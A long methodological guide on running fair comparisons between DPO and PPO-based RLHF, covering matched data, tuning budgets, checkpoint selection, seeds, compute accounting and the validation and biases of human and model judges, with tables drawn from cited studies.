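PPO leads DPO by 13.6 points from the weaker start and by 2.3 from the stronger one. Giving the benefit of SFT to the DPO side alone would have produced a lead of 1 point. The gap probably narrows with the stronger start because offline DPO never trains on its own answers, so it suffers more when the starting model writes very differently from the answers in the dataset. If a gap shrinks sharply when both sides restart from a better SFT model, the original starting model caused much of it.

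ORPO normally has no separate SFT stage, but it can be adapted for such a comparison. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) added an SFT stage, removed the SFT term from ORPO's loss and added a $\beta$ like DPO's. The SFT term is largely redundant after a separate SFT stage because ORPO's preference term already raises the probability of the chosen answer. These changes improved ORPO, but the result is no longer the published method, so anyone who uses it in a comparison should say so.

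Both sides should also train on the same preference pairs, filtered in the same way. Xu and colleagues' work on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, shows how much filtering can affect results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put safety first. They tried dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe, then also dropping pairs in which both were safe. Helpfulness here is a reward model's score, and higher is better.

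| Pairs used | Helpfulness, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Safe answers, PPO | Safe answers, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | −1.62 | 99.5% | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 5.88 | 2.46 | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer | −8.04 | −2.86 | 94.9% | 95.8% |

PPO does much better than DPO on the full data, but DPO does better on both measures in the last row. Those remaining pairs differed only in safety, so the reward model learned nothing about helpfulness and PPO often learned to refuse. In the main SafeRLHF benchmark, however, the PPO scores come from the run on all pairs and the DPO scores from the run on the most heavily filtered pairs. That DPO model also had extra SFT on safe answers, while the PPO model did not. PPO may well be better on this dataset, but the benchmark compares models that differ in both training data and method.

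*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) was stricter and trained both methods on exactly the same data, cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 examples to save compute. PPO did better on average. When trained on some datasets, such as pairs from Stack Exchange, PPO improved on the SFT model but DPO did not.

### Prompts without labels

Once PPO has a reward model, it needs only prompts, so it can train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. This is an advantage of RLHF, and a team choosing between complete pipelines should let PPO use it. In a comparison of methods, however, the extra prompts make it unclear whether a difference in results comes from the training algorithm or from exposure to new material.

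If the preference pairs contain few medical questions and PPO also trains on 20,000 unlabelled ones, PPO's gains will tend to cluster on medical test prompts, which a breakdown of the win rate by topic would show. A cleaner check is to run PPO twice, once on the prompts from the preference pairs and once with the extra prompts added. The difference between the two runs shows how much the extra prompts helped. Self-sampled and online DPO can also use these prompts because a reward model supplies the labels, but offline DPO can't.

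### The reward model

A reward model can bring extra labels into a comparison unnoticed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained DPO on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat prompts. Their PPO runs used the same prompts, but the rewards came from public 8-billion-parameter reward models. This was not a problem in their study, which compared each method only with a modified version of itself. In a comparison between DPO and PPO, PPO would have benefited from all the labels used to train the public reward models. It would also have received rewards from a network several times the size of the smaller policies, which had 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters.

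The relabelling arm described earlier can detect this. If DPO improves a great deal when trained on the reward model's labels for the fixed pairs, better labels explain part of PPO's lead.

For the main comparison, the reward model should start from the same SFT checkpoint as DPO and train on the same preference pairs. Any additional PPO run with a stronger reward model should be labelled separately. The reward model and DPO's implicit reward should both be used to rank the same held-out pairs. If the reward model's rankings are less accurate, PPO had a poorer signal than DPO extracted from the same data.

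### The tuning budget

Xu and colleagues also measured how much a PPO baseline depends on its set-up. They began with a plain version that used batches of 64 answers, then added three changes one after another:

1. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
2. A larger batch, of 512 answers by default, makes each update less noisy.
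3. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty holds the policy back less as training goes on.

They tested each version on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. A reward model that was not used in training scored the dialogue answers. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts. "DPO in rounds" trains repeatedly on newly sampled answers.

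| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO in rounds | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

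On introductory problems, plain PPO scores 16 points lower than DPO trained in rounds, while the final version of PPO scores 10 points higher. A comparison using only plain PPO would have clearly favoured DPO.

PPO's lead on dialogue seems to depend much less on the three changes, which add only 0.012 to its HH-RLHF reward. Even without them, PPO beats both DPO in rounds and offline DPO, which scored 0.611. But PPO was sensitive to the KL coefficient $\beta$ on this task. When Xu and colleagues doubled it from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.629, below DPO in rounds and barely above offline DPO. Offline DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as $\beta$ went from 0.05 to 0.2. One poor choice of $\beta$ could therefore have hidden most of PPO's lead over offline DPO. The DPO paper used an existing PPO model for dialogue and had no such sweep to rule this out.

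DPO needs tuning too. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied the learning rate and $\beta$ together on five models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings scored below it.

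Good settings did not carry over reliably from one model size or dataset to another. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, larger models did better with lower learning rates. Tuning on the 0.6-billion-parameter model was particularly unreliable because two model judges ranked its settings in nearly unrelated orders (rank correlation −0.27), whereas the correlation on the larger models was at least 0.90. A DPO baseline that copies its settings from another paper is therefore untuned, even if that paper tuned them well.

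The tuning measure also matters. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat quality was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and the best for fixed-answer benchmarks was five times as high. If one method is tuned on chat win rates and the other on multiple-choice questions, a later chat comparison favours the first.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned offline methods more evenly, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each, or at least 24 settings. One of their three main set-ups was summarising Reddit posts. After tuning, many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. The main remaining difference was between losses that compare the two answers in a pair, such as DPO's and SimPO's, and losses that push each answer up or down separately. The study included no reinforcement learning, so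 it supports using DPO to represent the offline methods but does not show how DPO compares with PPO. Spangher and colleagues did include reinforcement learning, and spread about 3,500 runs over 17 algorithms.

Uneven tuning usually shows in a paper's appendix, which lists a search range for one method and a single setting for the other. A best setting at the edge of the search range is another warning sign, because a better one may lie outside it. The most informative check is to plot each method's best validation score against the number of runs tried. If PPO's curve is still rising at the end and DPO's is flat, PPO needed more runs.

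### Choosing a checkpoint

Preference training can go on too long, so the last checkpoint is often not the best. Both sides should save checkpoints at similar intervals and use the same rule to choose among them. Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints and hyperparameters by win rate against the SFT model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and used AlpacaEval only for the final test.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score inflates the reported result. If five equally good checkpoints have measured win rates that each carry an independent error of 2 points, the highest of the five will on average look 2.3 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller, but a method that reports the best of five checkpoints still has an advantage over a method that has only one.

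Validation prompts remove most of this inflation, but both sides have to use them. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained PPO for five epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but trained DPO for a fixed two epochs. Checkpoint selection could therefore protect only PPO from a decline late in training. It might have helped DPO little, but readers cannot tell from the paper.

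Sometimes the choice matters a great deal. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared relatives of online DPO that train in rounds on newly sampled answers. They extended an older method, INPO, from three rounds to six so that it matched the compute of their own method, DENPO.

| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
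| DENPO, round 3 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| INPO, last of six rounds | 45.6 | 33.8 |
| INPO, best score in six rounds | 54.0 | 51.8 |

On Arena-Hard, DENPO beats the last INPO checkpoint by 20 points and the best one by 2. INPO got worse with further training, so giving it more compute and testing only its last checkpoint would have made it look weaker.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gave several DPO baselines a second epoch because its proposed method trained on twice as much data. Two baselines improved, from 54.9% to 57.6% and from 53.7% to 59.5%, but a third fell from 61.3% to 56.1%. A fair comparison uses the epoch that did better on validation prompts for each baseline.

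DPO's validation loss is a poor guide for choosing settings, although it needs no generated text. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, more than halfway from the best chat score to the worst, and at 0.6 billion parameters it was the worst setting. Generating answers to a few hundred validation prompts takes more compute but measures the output quality being compared. Training runs also gave useful rankings after 20–30% of their steps, so a team can drop weak settings early.

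### Seeds, and a study of 240 runs

The random seed determines the order of the training examples and, in online training, the answers the model samples. Runs that differ only in their seeds therefore produce different models, and comparing one run per method cannot separate this variation from the effect of the method. Three seeds per method are a sensible minimum for the final settings, but one is acceptable for tuning runs.

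Changing the random seed also has to change the training run. Li found a bug in his own study, which covered eight algorithms at four model sizes and 20 versions of the DPO loss, in about 240 runs. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which divides training examples among the processors, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another, and Li's code did not. As a result, all the offline runs of a method saw the data in the same order, and DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

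After the bug was fixed, the three DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below the original figure. SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 12.4% and 16.5%. With the bug, the spread between seeds was zero, which would have made even a tiny gap between methods look certain. The easiest check for this bug is whether the training losses differ from seed to seed.

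Li tested mathematics, so his results, such as the reversal between sizes, can inform the design of a comparison but do not show which method is better at dialogue, summarisation or machine translation. The table gives the share of correct answers. Under strict grading, an answer counts only if it is in the required format; under flexible grading, the correct number can appear anywhere in the text.

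| | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict grading, SFT goes from first to last and SimPO from last to first. Under flexible grading, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth, so SimPO's win came largely from tidier formatting. Li reran the repaired code only at 1.5 and 3 billion, which leaves one effective run per method at 7 billion. The 7-billion models were also trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, although using LoRA made little difference at 3 billion. These limits weaken the evidence for the reversal, but it is still a good reason for teams to compare methods at the model size they intend to use.

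Li used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for all the methods in the table, which is not the same as tuning them equally. SimPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. These values set a target gap of $\gamma/\beta = 5$ between the chosen and rejected answers in average log-probability per token. Meeting that target would make the chosen answer's tokens about 150 times as likely, by geometric mean, as the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2 or more, which with the same $\gamma$ lowers the target to 0.25 or less. SimPO's poor score on the smaller model may be due more to this setting than to the method.

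The search for a better DPO loss has a similar weakness. None of the 19 alternatives beat plain DPO significantly, but ORPO was 4.1 points ahead. Its p-value of 0.013 missed the threshold of 0.0026, which Li lowered to allow for 19 comparisons. DPO's scores varied so much between its five seeds that even a variant as steady as ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to reach significance. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in their scores. The experiment rules out a very large improvement, but not one of 4 points, which would matter to most teams.

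### Decoding and length limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its full distribution. PPO often concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers, so its output may change little between the two, while a model with a flatter distribution may write noticeably worse at temperature 1. A single fixed temperature can therefore favour one method. Researchers can instead use validation prompts to pick a temperature for each method from the same short list. If that is too much work, they can at least report results at temperatures 0 and 1 to show whether the ranking depends on temperature.

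Wang and colleagues allowed every model 512 tokens in testing, but in training they limited their PPO models to 256 or 400 tokens, depending on the model. DPO learned from existing answers, to which that limit did not apply. Cutting off long answers before the reward model scores them can train a model to finish early. If a judge then favours longer answers, as many do, DPO benefits from a setting that is not usually considered part of the method.

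A low limit on answer length during testing hurts whichever model writes longer answers, because more of them are cut off. Setting the limit so high that almost no answer reaches it avoids this. Reporting each method's average answer length and share of truncated answers will show whether the limit was high enough.

### Three ways to match cost

"The same budget" can mean the same number of training runs, the same GPU-hours or the same number of human labels. A grid of three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and three batch sizes requires $3^3 = 27$ runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's DPO runs took 0.33 GPU-hours each and his GRPO runs 2.8, so the same 27 runs would take about 9 GPU-hours for DPO and 76 for GRPO. PPO with a learned reward model and a value network would take even more.

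The following example compares three methods, using 0.33 GPU-hours for an offline run and 2.8 for an online one. The win rates against the SFT model are invented. Offline DPO and PPO both use the same 10,000 labelled pairs in every run. The third method is DPO with those 10,000 pairs plus 5,000 new pairs of the model's answers, which raters label during each run.

| Matched on | Offline DPO | PPO | DPO with fresh human labels |
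|---|---|---|---|
| Runs (27 each) | 60% | 64% | **66%** |
| GPU-hours (about 9 each) | **60%**, 27 runs | 56%, 3 runs | 58%, 3 runs |
| Human labels (10,000 each) | 60%, 27 runs | **64%**, 27 runs | 55%, 1 run |

A different method wins depending on whether runs, GPU-hours or labels are held equal. With equal runs, DPO with fresh labels wins, but it has used 145,000 labels to the others' 10,000. With equal GPU-hours, offline DPO wins because it can try the whole grid of settings, while the other two can try only three. With equal labels, PPO wins because it can reuse its reward model in every run, whereas DPO with fresh labels has to divide its 10,000 labels between old and new pairs and has enough for only one run.

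Giving each method the same number of runs is the weakest of the three rules. It ignores how much compute each run uses, and it doesn't guarantee equal tuning, since PPO has more settings to get right than DPO. Equal GPU-hours suits a team with a fixed amount of hardware. To test whether an RL-free method can match RLHF, both sides should have equal labels and enough runs for their tuning curves to flatten. Researchers should then report the GPU-hours used, so that readers can decide whether, for example, a 4-point gain from PPO is worth eight times the compute.

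The outcome can also depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for protein-structure models, giving both the same number of labels. The gap was negligible at 100 labels and large at 500, because online DPO kept improving while offline DPO stayed flat. Language models may behave differently, but comparing the methods at two or three label budgets instead of one would reveal any such pattern.

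Nan and colleagues show a useful way to record the compute each method uses. They list the compute per prompt and the measured compute per round on eight H100 processors. XPO, the third method here, is online DPO with an added incentive to explore.

| | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per prompt | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Judge evaluations per prompt | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Training stages per round | 1 | 1 | 2 |
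| Tokens generated per round | 100 million | 54 million | 68 million |
| GPU-hours per round | 12.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 |

DENPO generates as many answers per prompt as INPO and needs fewer judge evaluations, but it takes more than twice the GPU-hours because it trains two models in each round. Comparing the two methods only by the number of answers would hide this difference in compute.

The same tally can be used to compare DPO with PPO. For each pass over a prompt, offline DPO generates no answers, online DPO generates and scores at least two, and GRPO with groups of four generates and scores four. PPO may need only one, but it also has to train a value network. The tally should include the compute used to train the reward model and have a separate column for human labels. Nan and colleagues did not need that column because a reward model supplied all their preferences.

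Methods can be matched on GPU-hours by comparing the saved checkpoints closest to a shared compute budget. *VERPO* (2026), a study of science questions and tool use, set the budget at the compute of a 200-step baseline run and used the checkpoint nearest that budget for each other method. Checkpoints were available every five steps, and the proposed method reached the budget after 94 steps on average. However, the learning rate usually falls during a run, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had the final steps at a low learning rate. It may therefore be worse than a shorter run planned to end at that point. For the final comparison, it is safer to retrain the chosen settings with a schedule that ends at the budget.

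## Choosing human raters and model judges

Even when two models are trained with equal data, tuning and compute, the choice of who or what compares their answers can decide which one wins. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several models to summarise Reddit posts and compared each with its SFT model twice, once with a reward model as judge and once with GPT-4.

| Win rate against SFT | Reward model | GPT-4 |
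|---|---|---|
| PPO, from LLaMA-7B | 77.1% | 56.5% |
| DPO, from LLaMA-7B | 53.8% | 64.5% |
| PPO, from LLaMA3-8B | 86.4% | 79.0% |
| DPO, from LLaMA3-8B | 60.0% | 41.5% |

With LLaMA-7B, PPO leads DPO by 23 points on the reward model's scores but trails by 8 on GPT-4's. With LLaMA3-8B, PPO leads on both. The paper describes no reward model other than the one that trained PPO, so the reward model's scores probably measure PPO with its own training signal. Twenty people also picked the best summaries, but none of the summaries they chose from came from DPO, so their votes can't settle the disagreement.

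### Keeping three roles apart

A comparison needs a measure of quality to train the models, to choose checkpoints and settings, and to evaluate the final models. These three measures should come from different sources, because any reward model's score reflects both quality and the reward model's errors. A method that raises the score does so partly by improving quality and partly by fitting those errors.

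Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of one unit, and the reward model's errors have the same spread but are unrelated to quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises the average score by 2.5 units, of which 1.25 are real improvement and 1.25 are error. If a DPO model improves quality by the same 1.25 units in ways unrelated to the reward model's errors, its score rises by only 1.25, so the reward model would rank best-of-16 far above an equally good competitor. With best-of-4 the inflation is only 0.73 units, so the advantage grows with the strength of the optimisation. PPO also optimises against the reward model, and does so throughout training. DPO can pick up some of the reward model's errors too, because it learns from the same preference pairs.

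Using the same model to label training data and judge the results can also favour DPO. If GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs for DPO while PPO used an unrelated reward model, GPT-4o as final judge would give DPO credit for matching GPT-4o's own preferences.

For a similar reason, checkpoint selection needs a different signal from the final evaluation. Fresh test prompts remove the luck involved in picking the best of several checkpoints, but not the judge's bias. A judge that favours bulleted lists will pick the checkpoint with the most lists on the validation prompts, then score it highly again on the test prompts. This bias most helps the method whose style varies most between checkpoints.

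One workable arrangement is to train with the reward model, choose checkpoints with a cheap judge from a second model family, and evaluate with human raters plus a judge from a third family. A reward model held out for evaluation, like the one Xu and colleagues used for dialogue, should also be trained on different preference pairs from the training reward model, because two models trained on the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes.

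### Cost and agreement

| | Cost of 1,000 comparisons | Agreement | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | About 67 hours, for two raters at two minutes each | 65% with each other on a close pair of summarisers, 87% on a lopsided one | Small and unrepresentative groups, attention to surface features |
| Model judges | $0.45 to $15 | 79–85% with human choices on chat answers | Order, length, preference for related models |
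| Held-out reward models | One short pass per answer | Varies, so needs checking on held-out human pairs | Length and style, errors shared with the training reward model |

The human agreement figures come from the DPO paper, and the two minutes are an assumption. The judge figures come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 models as judges. List prices in April 2026 ran from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, and the table assumes 1,500 tokens per comparison, with every pair judged in both orders. At these prices, it makes sense for people to judge a few hundred pairs and for a validated model to judge the rest.

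Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each label. $\kappa$ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with expert human judgements, the 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51.

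Most of the gap between raw agreement and $\kappa$ in Norman and colleagues' results probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and $\kappa$ seems to include. They attribute the whole gap to chance, but with three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is about a third. Their best judge's 84.9% raw agreement would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.77, whereas they report 0.51. Anyone quoting an agreement rate should therefore state how ties were handled.

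A judge's rank on one benchmark also poorly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest $\kappa$ on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. A team should therefore test its judge on the task it will evaluate.

### Position bias

Many model judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far the first answer's win rate differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

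A simple model shows the effect on a comparison. Assume that a judge like Qwen 3 8B picks the first answer on 38% of pairs whatever it contains, and judges the rest correctly. If PPO's answers are really better on 60% of prompts, its measured win rate depends on the order:

| Order | PPO's measured win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO always first | 75% |
| PPO always second | 37% |
| Random order | 56% |

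*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the usual remedy, which is to judge every pair in both orders and count it as a tie unless the two verdicts agree. In the example, 38% of pairs become ties and PPO still scores 56%. Swapping the order removes the position bias but can't recover the information the judge failed to use, so win rates shrink towards 50% even when the systems really differ. If a high share of verdicts depends on the order, a better judge is needed.

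Repeating a judgement with the responses in the same order will not expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B's judgements were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (a reliability of 0.992) because it kept favouring the same position.

Model judges tend to reverse more verdicts on harder pairs when the order of the two answers is swapped. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts reversed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. DPO and PPO models trained from the same SFT model may write very similar answers, so a judge that looks stable on public benchmarks could be less stable when comparing them.

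### Length bias

Length is a particular problem when comparing DPO with RLHF because the methods can produce answers of very different lengths, as online DPO and PPO did in He and colleagues' helpfulness experiment. Reward models can cause such differences. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that when a reward model was better at choosing a concise correct answer over a long wrong one, the policy trained with it depended less on length for its AlpacaEval score.

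Recent studies disagree about how much answer length still biases model judges. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they warn that they tried only one set of judging instructions. These correlations are also suspiciously small, since sampling noise alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. The way they computed the measure may have cancelled some of the effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checked whether each verdict went to the longer answer and found that most of its judges favoured length, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text were more vulnerable to length than to position. Measuring the chosen judge's length bias is safer than assuming that newer models no longer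 have it.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

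The $\theta$ terms represent overall quality. $\Delta_x$ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so increasing an already large length difference has little further effect. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. After fitting, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

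Suppose the fit gives a quality difference of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 1, with the prompt term omitted. The model's answers are 100 tokens shorter than the baseline's on 20% of prompts, equal in length on 20% and 100 tokens longer on 60%, so $s$ is 80.

| Length difference | Share of prompts | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 tokens | 20% | 26% | 45% |
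| 0 | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| +100 tokens | 60% | 66% | 45% |
| **All prompts** | 100% | **54%** | **45%** |

The model appears to win at 54%, but it loses at equal length. Its lead came from writing long answers on most prompts.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model, a preview version of GPT-4, to answer more briefly or in more detail. Before correction, the brief answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's normal answers, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

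RL-free methods can also exploit length. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction, and one trained with KTO dropped from 33.2% to 29.7%. Both models wrote longer answers than the baseline.

A developer can exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to shortness. In one test, this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the inflated score to 12.2%. A simpler method, which averages the win rates on prompts where the model wrote more and prompts where it wrote less, was much easier to exploit.

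If a model writes more on the prompts it handles best, the regression can also attribute some of its answers' quality to $\phi_{m,b}$, and removing the length term then removes that quality from the score. In summarisation, brevity is part of the task, so controlling for length removes a real advantage. Studies should therefore report the raw win rate and the average answer lengths alongside the controlled rate. A study that compares two methods can use one as the baseline for the other. Estimating the difficulty of each prompt requires results from many models, so a small study can leave out the difficulty term.

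### Preference for related models

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Its title suggests that labels saying who wrote an answer can also bias the verdict, so answers should be shown to the judge without model names.

A judge may also favour models that learned from its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate student models on each set of answers, then had all three models judge the students. Their leakage score measures how much better a student does under its related judge, the model whose answers it was trained on. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under that judge and 40% under an unrelated one, the average is 50%,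 and 60% is a fifth higher than that. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, so the effect depends on the models involved. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

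DPO had a leakage score of only 5.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its pairwise training. But in the DPO experiment the related models supplied only the preference labels, whereas in SFT they wrote whole answers for the students to copy. The score may be lower simply because labels carry less style than text.

When the arms start from the same SFT model, much of this bias cancels between them. The bias returns when only one arm trains on text from the judge's model family, for example when the judge is a GPT model and GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers for offline DPO, while PPO trained on its own samples. It is best to choose a judge from a family that supplied none of the answers, labels or reward models.

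Where no judge is clearly unrelated to the models being compared, using several judges from different families provides a check. In an early test by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 above themselves. *Judging the Judges* also found that judges' preferences between families varied and did not always favour their own. Results should be reported separately for each judge, since an average can hide cases where judges rank models in opposite orders. Using several judges does not correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

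Telling a model judge to be fair may not reduce its bias. Li and colleagues used human labels to compare how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students with how often it wrongly favoured other models. The difference was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of human-labelled examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

### Validating a judge against people

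A validation study should use answers from the models under comparison, because a judge's errors depend on what it reads. The steps are:

1. Sample pairs from the main comparison and from at least one other comparison, and hide which model wrote which answer.
2. Have two people judge each pair independently, with the same question that the judge will get.
3. Run the judge on those pairs in both orders, at least three times.
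4. Compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, as raw percentages and as $\kappa$.
5. Compare the win rates, and count the judge's errors in each direction.
6. Fix the prompt, then confirm the result on new pairs.

The human study in the DPO paper shows why the fifth step matters. Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to judge 25 pairs of Reddit summaries each. Each pair compared a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO at temperature 0.25, SFT at temperature 0.25 or PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points. With the concise prompt, it was also told that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is precise and concise.

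| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Concise prompt's agreement with humans | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Simple prompt's agreement with humans | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Humans' agreement with each other | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

DPO beat PPO under the concise prompt and lost under the simple one. The models, summaries and judge were the same, so only the prompt wording changed the winner. With about 150 pairs, the standard error of each GPT-4 win rate is roughly 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. Still, with only one prompt, the reported winner would have depended on which prompt was used.

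Agreement rates would have led the researchers to the wrong prompt. On the DPO pairs, the simple prompt agreed with people more often, 70% of the time against 67%, and both figures beat the 65% agreement between people. The win rates and agreement rates together show which way the errors fell:

| Share of DPO–PPO judgements | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human chose DPO, GPT-4 chose PPO | 20.5% | 18.5% |
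| Human chose PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Total disagreement | 30% | 33% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors with the simple prompt than with the concise one, but more than two-thirds of them went against DPO. The errors with the concise prompt were more evenly split, so they mostly cancelled out in the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues report that with the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking for concision seems to have offset part of that bias. The concise prompt best matched the human win rates, even though the human raters saw the simple wording and so answered a different question.

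The last column shows why raw agreement needs a correction for chance. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 in 83% of those comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would agree with them 83% of the time. The judge with the concise prompt agreed only slightly more often, at 85%. Its $\kappa$ is about 0.40 there and 0.33 on the DPO pairs, a much smaller gap than the one between its raw agreement rates of 85% and 67%.

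With the concise prompt, the model judge also rated PPO at temperature 0 more highly than people did in all three match-ups, by 4, 11 and 5 points, so its error varied with the opponent. Rafailov and colleagues chose this prompt for their main results after comparing its verdicts with the human ones. A second batch of human judgements would have shown whether its advantage held up.

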